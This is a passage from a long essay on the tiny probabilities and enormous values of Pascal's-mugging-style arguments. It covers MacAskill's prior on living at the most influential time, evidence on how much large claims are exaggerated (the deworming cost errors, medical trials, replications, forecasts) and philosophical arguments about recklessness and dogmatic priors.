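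In a note added later to *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill called the original argument "very poorly stated". He conceded to Kiely that he had made a mistake in averaging, but argued that being the most influential person matters much less in a small population than in a vast one, so altruists should consider only the vast futures, where the prior is still tiny. Kiely answered that a future may be short because people failed to prevent a catastrophe. That seems right, since a doctor who failed to treat a curable baby had power over eighty years of life even if the baby lived for only one.

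This reply also weakens the leverage penalty, which divides by the number of people who actually live. If humanity misses its chance to create 10^24 lives, those lives never exist, so they can't make it improbable to be one of the people who missed it. A strict believer in self-sampling could still predict from the doomsday argument that any attempt to prevent the catastrophe will fail, but few people would accept that as a reason not to deflect an asteroid.

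Adding past people to the comparison doesn't justify MacAskill's prior either. Nobody can send money to the past, so past people's influence doesn't affect the choice between spending and saving. This holds even though at least 100 billion people have already lived, which makes the chance of being among the million most influential in all of history at most 1 in 100,000. MacAskill also believes that people today are more influential than any earlier generation.

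That belief supports his separate inductive argument. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, accepted torture and knew nothing about how long humanity might last. We would rather such a person had passed their money on to us than spent it trying to improve the distant future. Since knowledge is still growing, MacAskill expects later people to be more influential than we are.

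Mogensen finds it odd that earlier people should have less influence, since their actions shaped everyone who came later, including us. MacAskill can claim they had less only because he counts much of what they achieved through later people as investment. Yet he treats recruiting altruists as investment while allowing that shaping a lasting religion might be direct spending. If investment meant spending for the sake of the distant future, all work against extinction would be investment, leaving no choice between investment and direct spending. The rise in influence over time could also mislead a donor, because the growth of knowledge is no reason to save if saving has become more valuable at the same rate as spending. And by MacAskill's own rule for setting priors, we are very unlikely to be more influential than the 100 billion people before us.

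### Priors that favour early centuries

Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a book on existential risk, objected in the comments on the 2019 post that a uniform prior is wrong because some decisive events can happen only once. If humanity goes extinct in one century, it can't do so in a later one, so the chance that a given century is the decisive one should fall with time.

Ord illustrates this with Laplace's rule of succession. Suppose an event has the same unknown chance of happening in every century, and every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. After n centuries without the event, the probability that it happens in the next one is 1/(n + 2). Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, which gives about 1 in 2,000. Ord prefers to measure history in lives. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so the next century is more like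 a twentieth of history so far, and the probability rises to about 5%. (A variant he likes better gives 2.5%.)

MacAskill replied that, under this rule, the first human should have thought it 50% likely that he was the strongest person who would ever live. The rule's probabilities also don't sum to 1. If there will be exactly three people, their chances of being the most influential are 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12, which sum to 3/4. Ord answered that he wouldn't use the rule for strength, only where one event rules out later ones.

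That is a fair restriction, but it means Ord and MacAskill were estimating different things. Ord's 5% is the chance of a decisive event this century, while MacAskill's figure is the chance that a particular person is among the most influential. If a decisive event this century would put the million most influential people all among the 10 billion alive for it, each of those 10 billion has a 5% × 1/10,000 chance of being one of them, or 1 in 200,000. That chance is small, but it is five trillion times MacAskill's figure.

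The past is a bigger problem for Ord's prior. Laplace's rule gives only a 1-in-2,001 chance that 2,000 centuries would pass without the event, which Ord admits reflects poorly on the prior. Dividing history instead into twenty blocks with equal numbers of lives raises the chance to 1 in 21. Someone who began with 10% confidence in this version, and otherwise expected an uneventful past, should now give it only about 0.5%. That version would then add about 1 in 4,000 to the chance of a decisive event in the coming century. Uncertainty about the right prior still rules out the tiniest probabilities, but it helps Ord's case less than he first suggested.

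Shulman gave two more concrete reasons to expect early people to have more influence. As the population grows, any fixed amount of money or effort becomes a smaller share of the total. And if extinction or a permanent settlement of values has even a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, one of them will almost certainly happen within a million years, leaving later people little to decide. MacAskill thought these were powerful arguments, but he said people might be unable to influence the distant future until they have computers the size of solar systems, in which case the most influential time would come late.

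Another commenter pointed out that Ord's prior makes great influence likely mainly in short futures. Ord replied with a related rule from the astrophysicist Richard Gott, that there is an x% chance of being among the first x% of all people. The chance that the total population will exceed k times the number who have lived so far is then 1/k. Because this chance is inversely proportional to k, the expected number of people is again infinite, though Ord warned that this result may be brittle. If the total cannot exceed 10^24 people, the expected total is 10^11 × (1 + ln 10^13), about 31 times the 10^11 people who have lived so far.

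### Influence without the record

Someone deciding what to do needs to know how much influence she has, not whether anyone will ever have more. A donor to an asteroid search protects the same number of people whether or not someone in the year 50,000 will have a better opportunity. MacAskill credits Greg Lewis with a version of this point, which is that we only need to compare the present with times we can send resources to, perhaps the next thousand years.

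MacAskill answers that a more influential time within that period would still be a reason to save. But the money must still serve the donor's cause when that time comes. One commenter cited limited data suggesting that people in two groups had abandoned their altruistic values at rates of 11% and 18% a year. If a fund had an 11% chance of losing its purpose each year and earned 5%, an initial $100 would be worth about 11 cents to the original cause, in expectation, after a century. MacAskill thought careful donors could keep the annual risk below 2%, and at 2% the expected value would be about $1,700. Saving is therefore a strong alternative to spending only if institutions can keep their original purpose for far longer than most have.

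He also replies that some claims do require certain people to be the most influential ever, or close to it. One example is the claim that a single group's handling of AI will settle the whole future. The low prior is a real obstacle to that claim, but a much smaller one to the claim that $100 will slightly reduce a risk that millions of people could also help to reduce.

In the 2019 post, MacAskill wrote that, given the stakes, even a 0.1% chance of living at the decisive time might be enough to put work on extinction ahead of short-term projects. He didn't conclude that people should ignore the distant future. A probability of 0.1% is far too high to cancel out the size of a future with 10^24 people.

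### Simulated early humans

The same post gives another reason to doubt our apparent influence. If later civilisations can simulate their ancestors in detail, they may be especially interested in simulating the period that decided the future. Most people who seem to live in that period would then be in simulations, where preventing extinction may achieve little because the simulation will probably end soon. MacAskill was reluctant to rely on this, since a more ordinary explanation is that the argument for our importance is mistaken.

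A commenter considered three possible explanations for why she seems to live at the most influential time. She really does, with a prior of 0.001; she is in a simulation, with a prior of 0.1; or a convincing but wrong argument has misled her, with a prior of 0.01. If each is equally likely to make her seem influential, we divide each prior by their sum, 0.111. The simulation then has a probability of 90%, the wrong argument 9% and real influence 0.9%. These results depend almost entirely on the simulation's prior of 0.1. If it were one in a million, the probability would be 91% for the wrong argument and 9% for real influence.

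Shulman replied that simulations needn't reduce the importance of the people who really shape the future. In his example, these people influence 10^60 future people, and later civilisations simulate them 10^50 times. Suppose a woman who doesn't know whether she is an original or a simulation can help either the future or one neighbour, and simulated neighbours matter as much as real ones. If she considers only her own effects, her chance of being the original is about 1 in 10^50, so she expects to help 10^10 future people. If she chooses for all her copies at once, she can help 10^60 future people or 10^50 neighbours. Either way, helping the future is 10^10 times better than helping neighbours, compared with 10^60 times if there were no simulations.

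This is close to Brian Tomasik's argument in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, which another commenter summarised. The argument can discount a future in proportion to its size, because a larger civilisation could run more simulations. Suppose 10^10 early humans share control over a future of N lives, and one in a billion of those lives is a simulation of one of these early humans. Each early human then influences N/10^10 lives and has N/10^19 copies. The ratio of lives influenced to copies is a billion, however large N is. With only a 1% chance that anyone will run such simulations, the ratio still levels off, at about 100 billion.

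The discount keeps growing only if a fixed share of the lives in larger civilisations are simulated early humans, and nobody knows what that share would be or whether such simulations are possible. The discount may also be too small to matter. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, with 10^24 future lives, $100 spent on asteroid detection does 20 billion times as much good as $100 spent on bednets. If one future life in a billion is a simulated early human, asteroid detection is still about 200,000 times better. Bednets do as much good only if the share reaches about one life in 5,000.

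## How often very large claims prove exaggerated

The leverage penalty and the simulation argument concern who could affect a vast future. The other reason for discounting large claims is that they are more exaggerated than small ones, which can be tested wherever someone later measured the actual size.

A claim ten times larger warrants the same concern only if it is exaggerated ten times as much. Estimates will also shrink somewhat in any study that starts from impressive results, because results selected for being impressive tend to be overestimates (the optimizer's curse).

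### The deworming estimate

In 2010, MacAskill defended a deworming charity using an estimate of $3.40 for a year of healthy life. The estimate came from *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, a major reference work from the World Bank, the World Health Organization and two other bodies. Its exact figure, $3.41, made treating intestinal worms the second most cost-effective health measure it listed, more than 90 times as cost-effective as treating drug-resistant tuberculosis. The chapter had 18 authors, including many of the leading experts.

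GiveWell was suspicious of the published figure, partly because another study had put the cost at $280. After months of correspondence with six scholars, it obtained the spreadsheet behind the figure. GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* (2011) reported five errors, and correcting them raised the estimated cost to $326.43, about 96 times the published figure. The people who made the estimate confirmed the major errors.

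Nearly all of the estimated benefit came from curing one symptom of one worm, a cognitive impairment caused by roundworm. Three mistakes inflated it.

| Mistake | Overstatement of this benefit |
| --- | --- |
| Treating every child at risk of the impairment as having it, when about 5% did | 20 times |
| Applying the number of cases among a million children to a group of 208,530 | about 5 times |
| Swapping the severity score of the impairment (0.024) with that of another symptom (0.463) | about 19 times |

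Together these errors overstated the benefit more than 1,800-fold. The total changed by much less because other symptoms also counted and correcting the remaining two errors, for a different worm, made deworming look better. A simple comparison with official figures would have exposed the problem. The spreadsheet implied that Latin American schoolchildren lost 11.2 million years of healthy life annually to this one impairment, while the official figure for all the effects of roundworm worldwide was 915,000. The same reference work also misplaced a decimal point for another kind of deworming, printing $3.36 to $6.92 instead of $336 to $692.

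The factor of 96 exaggerates how wrong the original figure was about deworming itself. The corrected spreadsheet still left out lifelong effects, and including them lowered the cost to $138.28. GiveWell's best estimate was $30 to $80, or 9 to 23 times the published figure. Happier Lives Institute's *Deworming and decay* objects that GiveWell's later model assumed 40 years of undiminished economic benefits, which conflicts with data from the main study the model used.

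GiveWell picked this estimate because it looked wrong, so we can't infer from it how common such errors are. In the comments, a GiveWell analyst argued that more extreme estimates should generally contain more extreme errors. The philosopher Nick Beckstead was less worried. For another highly rated intervention in the same work, he was 90% confident that simple calculation errors had not put the figure off by a factor of 100, and 70% confident for a factor of ten.

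Beckstead's guesses imply a surprisingly small discount. If all the serious errors are overestimates, then 70% of figures are roughly right, 20% are ten times too high and 10% are a hundred times too high. On average, the interventions are then worth 0.7 + 0.02 + 0.001, or about 72%, of what the figures imply. Even if every wrong figure described a worthless intervention, the average would only fall to 70%. Expected value therefore depends more on how often large claims are wrong than on how wrong the worst ones are.

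MacAskill accepted the errors but pointed out that GiveWell is deliberately critical. Someone who looked as hard for reasons deworming might be better than the published figure suggests, such as its effects on schooling and income, might find some too.

### Very large effects in medicine

Medical trials provide a much larger sample. According to Stanford Medicine's *Studies reporting 'very large' effects of new medical interventions frequently wrong* (2012), John Ioannidis wanted numbers instead of anecdotes about dramatic treatments that later disappoint. In *Empirical Evaluation of Very Large Treatment Effects of Medical Interventions* (2012), he and two colleagues searched 85,002 treatment comparisons from 3,082 systematic reviews. They called an effect very large if the odds of an outcome were at least five times as high in one group as in the other (an odds ratio of at least five). About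 16% of the comparisons included a trial with a statistically significant effect that large.

The researchers then examined 500 of these topics and compared the trial that found a very large effect with the combined result of all the trials on the same question. When that trial was the first one published, the combined effect was smaller in 90% of cases, and the median odds ratio fell from 11.88 to 4.20. When it came later, the combined effect was smaller in 98% of cases, and the median fell from 10.02 to 2.60. Only 46 of the 500 topics kept a very large, well-supported effect, and none of those concerned deaths. In the whole database, the researchers found just one treatment with a large and reliable effect on survival: oxygenating blood outside the body for newborns with severe breathing failure.

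So odds ratios of 10 or 12 were typically too high by a factor of three or four. The real exaggeration was probably greater, because the combined results still included the original trial. *Very large treatment effects in randomised trials as an empirical marker*, by Nagendran, Pereira and colleagues, made a stricter comparison, using only the 44 cases they found in which a large trial later tested the same effect. The large trial's result was closer to no effect in 43 of them, and in 19 it showed no significant effect in the original direction.

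Large trials were much more likely to confirm an early result when the original evidence was strong. They confirmed 19 of the 21 early trials whose results would have arisen by chance less than once in a thousand times, but only 6 of the other 23. All 44 early trials had reported very large effects, so a reader who looked only at the size of the claim would have treated them alike.

Small trials exaggerate effects because journals tend to publish statistically significant results, and when a study's power is low, only a lucky overestimate can reach significance. *Power* is the probability that a study will find a significant result if the effect is real. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a simulation by Gelman and Carlin of a study with 6% power. Its significant results were nearly ten times the true effect, and about one in four pointed in the wrong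 direction.

Most small trials don't exaggerate greatly. *The Impact of Study Size on COVID‐19 Treatment Outcomes* compared small and large trials of the same treatments. On average, the small trials' odds ratios were 0.85 times those of the large trials, where a lower odds ratio means a better result for the treatment. For small trials published before the first large one, the figure was 0.81. Correcting for this would reduce most early claims slightly.

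### Replication projects

None of these medical comparisons shows whether large effects shrink by a larger fraction than modest ones. Replication projects, in which researchers repeat published studies, provide better evidence on this because they cover effects of many sizes.

*The Quantification of Replicability* (2026) summarises earlier replication projects. One attempted to repeat 100 psychology studies in 2015 and found effects about half the original size on average. Another found in 2021 that replication effects were 85% smaller at the median. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo, Daley and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent project, which tested 274 positive claims from 164 papers in 54 journals. Of these claims, 55% produced a significant result in the original direction. The median correlation coefficient, which measures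 the strength of a relationship from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect one, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

They also reported medians for each field. The last column is calculated from these.

| Field | Original effect | Replication effect | Share lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychology | 0.29 | 0.11 | 62% |
| Economics | 0.28 | 0.13 | 54% |
| Business | 0.24 | 0.10 | 58% |
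| Political science | 0.16 | 0.05 | 69% |
| Education | 0.15 | 0.11 | 27% |
| Sociology | 0.10 | 0.03 | 70% |

Fields with larger original effects didn't consistently lose a larger share of the effect in replication. In the three fields with the largest original effects, those effects were on average about twice as large as in the bottom three, and the replication effects were still almost twice as large. If the discount grew in proportion to the original effect, the replication effects would be the same in both groups.

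Another comparison seems to give more support for discounting large claims. When Tyner and colleagues collected new data, the median effect size fell from 0.28 to 0.11, a loss of 61%. When they used existing data that the original researchers had not analysed, it fell from 0.13 to 0.10, a loss of 23%. However, the size of the original effects may not explain this difference, because most of the psychology and business replications used new data, while most of those in education and sociology used existing data.

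Across individual claims, the rank correlation between original and replication effects was 0.43. Larger original effects tended to be followed by larger replication effects, so the degree of exaggeration did not grow in full proportion to the claim. This evidence covers a narrow range, because the effects were expressed as correlations, which can't exceed 1, and most were between 0.05 and 0.6. It also concerns the strength of an effect, not the number of people affected.

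### Forecast and actual benefits

Forecasts for public investments are closer to the claims a donor hears, because people use them to ask for money. In *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021) compared forecasts with results for projects such as dams, railways, tunnels and bridges. Saïd Business School gives the sample as 2,062 investments in 104 countries between 1927 and 2018. Planners typically overestimated the ratio of benefits to costs by 50% to 200%, depending on the type of project. With errors of that size, a project that promised $1.50 of benefits for every dollar spent would deliver between 50 cents and a dollar.

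Flyvbjerg and Bester used a crude measure of benefits. They compared forecast use with actual use in the first year, such as the number of passengers on a new railway, because later figures are rarely available. If use builds up slowly, the shortfall over a project's life will be smaller. Earlier research by Flyvbjerg and two colleagues found that traffic forecasts were too high for nine in ten rail projects, but road forecasts were too low about as often as they were too high. A funder may therefore learn more from the kind of forecast, and perhaps from who needed it to be high, than from the number itself.

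### Warnings of catastrophe

Medical trials and railways involve thousands of people, or at most millions. The closest record for claims about hundreds of millions is past warnings about famine, environmental damage and disease.

The best-known failed forecast is in Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968), which predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed a few million people in that decade, so the forecast was too high by a factor of about 100. Ehrlich could not fairly claim that his warning had prevented the other deaths, since he had written that no emergency programme could prevent them.

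Systematic reviews show less exaggeration than that example suggests. Hausfather, Drake, Abbott and Schmidt (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, checked 17 forecasts of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the warming that followed, and 14 did once the reviewers replaced the forecasters' assumptions about emissions and other influences with what had happened. Scientists had not generally exaggerated how much warming to expect, although this doesn't test every claim about the harm it would do.

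Forecasters can also underestimate a disaster. In April 2020, when the pandemic was already under way, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and about 2,000 members of the public how many people in the UK would die of COVID-19 by the end of the year. The experts' median answer was 30,000 and the public's was 25,000. About 75,000 people died, more than twice either median.

Some predicted disasters don't happen because people act on the warnings. Chemists warned in 1974 that the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In 1985, researchers discovered a hole over Antarctica that the models had not predicted, and two years later governments agreed to phase out the gases. Newman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world without that agreement and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would have been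 destroyed by 2065. Their result assumes that production would have kept growing by 3% a year, but the original warning was, if anything, too mild.

It is harder to judge whether fears about the year-2000 bug were exaggerated. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so engineers feared that computers would treat 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent an estimated $300 billion or more on repairs, and very little went wrong. Countries that had done much less also had few failures, which suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary. But those countries depended less on old computer systems and benefited from software that others had already fixed, so their experience doesn't show that the danger was imaginary.

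A warning can be accurate even if the predicted event never happens. In March 2020, a team at Imperial College London estimated that COVID-19 would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain if nobody did anything to stop it. Despite extensive efforts to contain the virus, more than 200,000 people died over the following three years. The estimate looks several times too high when compared with deaths in 2020 alone, but it was for an epidemic that nobody tried to stop.

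### What the record leaves out

Successful prevention can make warnings look much less reliable than they were. Suppose experts issue 100 warnings, of which 20 concern real dangers, and governments prevent 15 of those 20 disasters. A historian who counts only the disasters that happened will conclude that five of the warnings were correct, when 20 were.

Lists of failed prophecies are also skewed, because the people who compile them usually start with the failures. A fair test would collect warnings when people made them, record the stated probabilities, and include disasters that nobody predicted. It would not count every disaster that failed to happen as a mistaken warning, since a 10% risk should come to nothing nine times out of ten. Very few famous warnings came with a probability, so even a complete list would be hard to score.

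The record of past predictions can't include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be around to record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) call the resulting gap in our evidence an *anthropic shadow*. If 1,000 civilisations each faced a 50% chance of a catastrophe that wipes out nine in ten of those it strikes, about 500 would be struck and 50 of those would survive, along with the 500 it missed. Only 50 of the 550 survivors, or 9%, would have the catastrophe in their history, so an estimate based on survivors' histories would be far below the true 50%. If the catastrophe always killed everyone, no survivor would have it in their history, whatever the true risk.

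A long list of failed predictions of human extinction therefore provides little evidence about the risk itself, though it can provide evidence about the people who made the predictions, for example if they kept naming new dates. Physical evidence can also help. Craters on the Moon record how often large objects strike this part of the Solar System, and they would be there whether or not humans had survived. The anthropic shadow does not apply to Ehrlich's failed forecast, because a famine that killed hundreds of millions of people would have left billions alive to confirm it.

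### How large a discount?

Dividing the claimed figure by two to four would often be about right for published effects and public projects. A single opaque estimate may deserve a larger discount, and deworming shows that even eminent experts can be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. Small samples and unchecked calculations are better reasons for a severe discount than the size of the claim alone. An uncheckable claim about a thousand lives deserves a heavier discount than a well-measured claim about a million.

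None of this supports a discount close to proportional to N. Suppose that claims about a thousand lives are accurate on average and that claims about 100 million are exaggerated a hundredfold, as Ehrlich's was. This assumption favors the discounter, because it treats a notorious failure as typical. Even so, the larger claim is 100,000 times the size of the smaller one and exaggerated only 100 times as much, so it still deserves a thousand times as much concern.

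In this example, a claim 100,000 times larger is exaggerated 100 times as much, so the exaggeration grows as N^0.4, where N is the number of lives claimed. If the same trend held up to 10^24 lives, we would divide the claim by about 250 million, which leaves 4 × 10^15 lives. A discount that grew in proportion to N would leave a thousand.

A trend extended sixteen powers of ten beyond the last data point is unreliable. Exaggeration could grow much faster for claims that no one can check, and a stranger who promises 10^24 lives is better compared to fraudsters than to epidemiologists. But even with the trend extended this generously, past exaggeration falls short by a factor of four trillion of justifying a reduction from 10^24 lives to a thousand. Most of that reduction has to come from an argument about leverage.

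## The objection that the discount is dogmatic

A listener who cuts 10^24 claimed lives down to a thousand relies mostly on her prior, because past exaggeration explains little of the cut. Critics call such a prior dogmatic. They think people should work out what to believe from the evidence before deciding what to do, and that someone who decides she shouldn't have to pay the mugger, then picks a prior that lets her refuse, has done this backwards.

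### Where the prior comes from

Some defenders of the discount admit to reasoning this way. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum assumes that people should maximise expected value and that helping twice as many people is twice as good, so value has no upper limit. If some available action has infinite expected value, comparing options becomes practically impossible. The contributor concludes that we should adopt a prior that gives large effects little probability and infinite effects none, because we will choose well if the world fits this prior and never had any hope of doing so otherwise.

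That last step is wrong, because a false prior can do harm. Suppose a woman could deflect an asteroid and has good but not overwhelming evidence of this. If her prior stops her from believing that she could affect billions of people, she will let the asteroid hit, whereas with a different prior she would have saved them.

A prior based on experience is less open to the charge of dogmatism. Karnofsky expected most actions to do a modest amount of good because of what he had seen, and he could apply the same prior to claims he wanted to believe. But experience justifies only a limited discount. If someone has made 10,000 decisions and none of them affected a billion people, Laplace's rule of succession gives her next decision about a 1-in-10,000 chance of doing so. To justify a probability of 1 in 10^24, she has to assume that the probabilities follow a particular curve far beyond anything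 she has observed.

The counting argument is a better defence. It implies that a random person is unlikely to have great leverage, whether or not she wants the responsibility. Someone who doubts her own leverage for this reason is no more dogmatic than someone who expects to lose a lottery. Critics can still ask whether she should regard herself as a random person. People can also apply a counting rule dogmatically, as the Muggle did in rejecting well-tested physics.

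### The devil's tickets

People try to solve the problem with their priors partly because the alternatives are so unattractive. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine someone on her deathbed. God gives her a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with probability 0.999 and otherwise nothing. He then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and cuts the chance of getting them by 0.1%.

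| Trades made | Years of life if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10^100 | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | about 1 in 5 × 10^21 |

Each trade looks good and raises the expected number of years almost tenfold, but a woman who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night.

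Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory for comparing risky options must be *reckless*, *timid* or *non-transitive*. On a reckless theory, which other philosophers call fanatical, a tiny chance of a large enough payoff is better than any sure good, however tiny the chance. On a timid theory, the woman should stop trading at some point where no increase in the payoff, however large, could make up for a slightly lower chance of getting it. On a non-transitive theory, each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first. No other kind of theory is possible because, if she shouldn't refuse any trade and "better than" carries over from one trade to the next, the last ticket must be better than the first.

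Few people want to give up transitivity, and Beckstead and Thomas largely set that option aside. Timidity may seem sensible for someone who would be content with a million years, but it is harder to defend when other people's lives depend on the choice. In the Global Priorities Institute's summary of the argument, each extra ticket saves ten times as many people, and anyone who follows a timid theory must at some point refuse to save ten times as many because the odds drop by 0.1%.

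Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of switching on, and will save 1,000 people if it does. An engineer offers to modify it so that it saves 10,000, except that one time in a hundred it saves only 999. That is clearly an improvement. A second modification raises the usual number to 100,000 and lowers the number in the bad case to 998. After a thousand such modifications, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 people and otherwise saves nobody. If a theory ranks the original machine above this one, it implies that at least one of the modifications was not an improvement, even though each saves ten times as many people in the usual case and only one fewer in the unlikely bad case.

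Timid theories can also make a choice on Earth depend on what happens in distant galaxies. If value has an upper limit and the rest of the universe is already close to it, then rescuing millions of people from poverty adds almost no value. That seems absurd, since nobody in those galaxies affects the rescue or is affected by it.

However, *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) shows that the principle behind this complaint can't hold in general. The principle is that things we can't affect never change which of two gambles is better. Suppose someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. Gamble W creates 2 happy lives if this takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. Gambles X and Y each have the same odds as W but create one fewer life in every case, so W is better than either. The principle then implies that W here and another W in a distant galaxy are better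 than X here and Y there.

Russell then links the gambles with one extra coin flip. If the coin lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates one less than twice whatever W creates. If it lands tails, X and Y swap. X and Y each still have the same odds as before, but together they always create the same number of lives as two copies of W. So the principle implies that one total is better than an identical total. A version restricted to gambles with finitely many outcomes avoids this contradiction and still supports recklessness, but Russell sees little reason to believe the restricted version once the general one has failed.

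### When the odds are given

A discounter who met the devil could say that she doesn't trust him. If her trust falls tenfold with each zero he adds, every ticket he offers is worth less than a year to her, and she keeps God's ticket. This is sensible, but it doesn't answer the paradox, because the chances in the table already account for all her doubts, including those about him. If she counts every year equally and maximises expected value, she should make all 50,000 trades. That makes her theory reckless, though she may expect never to receive such an offer.

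Beckstead and Thomas mention doubts of this kind, but they use them to defend recklessness. They suggest that people may dislike reckless gambles partly because, in real life, they would suspect weak evidence, a trick or a hallucination. In an example that rules these out, taking the gamble might be reasonable. They still find recklessness hard to accept for other reasons, and they consider avoiding it through limits on value, aversion to risk or ignoring very small probabilities. Russell considers similar options, and neither paper proposes a prior that makes large payoffs improbable.

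The philosopher Alan Hájek discussed a related puzzle in a 2022 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. In the St Petersburg game, a casino tosses a coin until it lands heads and pays $2 if this takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds $1 to the expected winnings, which are therefore infinite, yet most people wouldn't pay even $100 to play. With a real casino, doubt about whether it could pay the largest prizes greatly reduces the game's expected value. A casino with about a trillion dollars could not pay the full prize if the game went beyond forty tosses, so the game would be worth only about $40.

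But philosophers can stipulate that the casino always pays, and nobody doubts the odds of a fair coin. Hájek sorts the replies into five kinds. We can change how much weight the probabilities get, how much we value the payoffs, the formula that combines them, or the rule that we should maximise the result. He has defended the fifth, which is to accept that the game has infinite value. A game that stops after ten tosses is worth 10, one that stops after eleven is worth 11, and the full game is better than all of these. (The Forum contributor remembered Hájek as reluctantly sympathetic to dogmatism in practice, but wasn't sure of having understood him correctly.)

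A sceptical prior can be used to answer someone who says that you can't rule out saving 10^24 lives, so you must give it at least a one-in-a-million chance. Being unable to rule something out doesn't set a minimum probability for it. The prior is a much weaker objection when someone has good reasons for a particular small chance. In a close election with ten million voters, for example, one vote may have roughly a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding the result. If the result matters equally to all ten million, the expected benefit of voting for the better side is as large as one person's whole stake in the election. The Forum contributor accepts this argument, and a discounter can also accept a well-measured one-in-a-million risk from an asteroid.

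How to act on a small chance that everyone agrees about is therefore a separate question. Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, thinks we may rationally accept or decline a tiny chance of doing astronomical good. He proposes that we must reject an option only if another *stochastically dominates* it, meaning it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. On its own, this rule is very weak. It doesn't require anyone to prefer a 50% chance of saving 1,000 people to saving one person for certain, because the certain option is more likely to save at least one.

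Tarsney strengthens the rule by including the value the world contains apart from the choice, which nobody knows. If this uncertainty is wide enough, the 50% chance of saving 1,000 people becomes more likely than the alternative to bring the world's total value above any given level, so the rule requires it. An option meets this condition much less easily when nearly all its expected value comes from a tiny chance of a vast payoff. Tarsney can therefore let people refuse such gambles without changing the probabilities. A discounter could adopt his rule and still need her prior to decide what the probabilities are.

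Russell doubts that these puzzles arise only in imaginary cases involving devils and casinos. Humanity may last a very long time, and there may be many other species in the universe, so he thinks very good and very bad outcomes deserve significant probability. That is a good reason not to adopt a prior that excludes a vast future, but it doesn't show that any particular donation has much chance of securing such a future.

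### The comparison with Occam's razor

The Forum contributor's more interesting defence is that everyone already relies on a prior they can't justify. Suppose a coin lands heads 99 times in a row. If all sequences of 100 tosses were equally likely beforehand, the next toss is still as likely to be tails as heads, because one of the two remaining sequences ends in heads and the other in tails. If the coin instead has a fixed bias, and every possible bias was equally likely beforehand, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 100/101.

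Nobody can learn from experience alone which prior to start with, because learning from experience already requires a prior. People generally rely on Occam's razor and treat simpler hypotheses as more likely. Its past success is evidence for it only if they already expect the future to resemble the past. The contributor suggests that we can accept the discount because we couldn't make decisions without it, just as we accept Occam's razor because we couldn't learn anything without it.

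A commenter replied that many other assumptions would also make learning possible. Someone could follow Occam's razor everywhere except for one bizarre hypothesis, which she favours for no reason, and still learn about almost everything else. The need to learn therefore doesn't show that her exception is a mistake. The contributor had no good answer and accepted that this defence of Occam's razor probably had gaping holes.

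The same problem is worse for the discount, because priors that all justify refusing the mugger can disagree about ordinary decisions. Suppose one person gives a 1/N prior to being able to save N people, and another gives 1/N². Both then see evidence with a likelihood ratio of a million that they could save a million people. The first now expects to save about 500,000 people and the second about one. A third person treats claims normally up to a trillion lives and dismisses everything above that, so she may have believed she could save a million people even before seeing the evidence. All three can refuse a mugger who promises 10^50 lives, so the fact that a prior justifies refusing him is no reason to prefer it to the others.

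The discount is also easier to replace than a preference among hypotheses. Without some such preference, nobody could predict anything, whereas someone troubled by infinite expected values could put a limit on value or adopt a rule like Tarsney's. These alternatives have their own problems, but they show that we can make decisions without the discount. The analogy still establishes the weaker claim that a prior can be reasonable even if nobody can derive it from evidence.

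### Can anyone be that confident?

Another objection is that people make too many mistakes to justify such extreme probabilities. Someone who gives claims a probability of 1 in 10^24 should expect only one in a trillion trillion of them to be true, and no philosophical argument deserves that much trust. Suppose a woman is 99.9% confident that the chance of being able to save N people is 1/N. If this rule is mistaken, she thinks the claim in front of her has a one-in-a-million chance of being true, however large N is. Her overall probability is then about 1/N plus one in a billion.

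| Lives claimed | Expected lives if she fully trusts the rule | Expected lives with 0.1% doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 1 | 1 |
| 1 billion | 1 | 2 |
| 1 trillion | 1 | about 1,000 |
| 10^24 | 1 | about 10^15 |

Her small doubt hardly matters for a million lives, but for 10^24 lives it removes nearly all of the discount. Beckstead and Thomas describe a similar problem for someone nearly certain that value has an upper limit. If she gives any weight to a theory without a limit and combines the theories by a standard form of expected value, the unlimited theory will determine her decision once the payoff is large enough.

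The discounter can reply that everyone has to use extreme probabilities somewhere. Eighty tosses of a coin can produce more than 10^24 different sequences. A person who thinks the coin is fair must give each sequence less than a 1-in-10^24 chance, and doing so isn't arrogant. She can't give each one a more modest one-in-a-million chance because the probabilities would add up to far more than one, which is the reason Karnofsky gave about uncertain claims. For the same reason, the woman in the table can't give a one-in-a-billion chance to every story a stranger might invent if the stories contradict each other.

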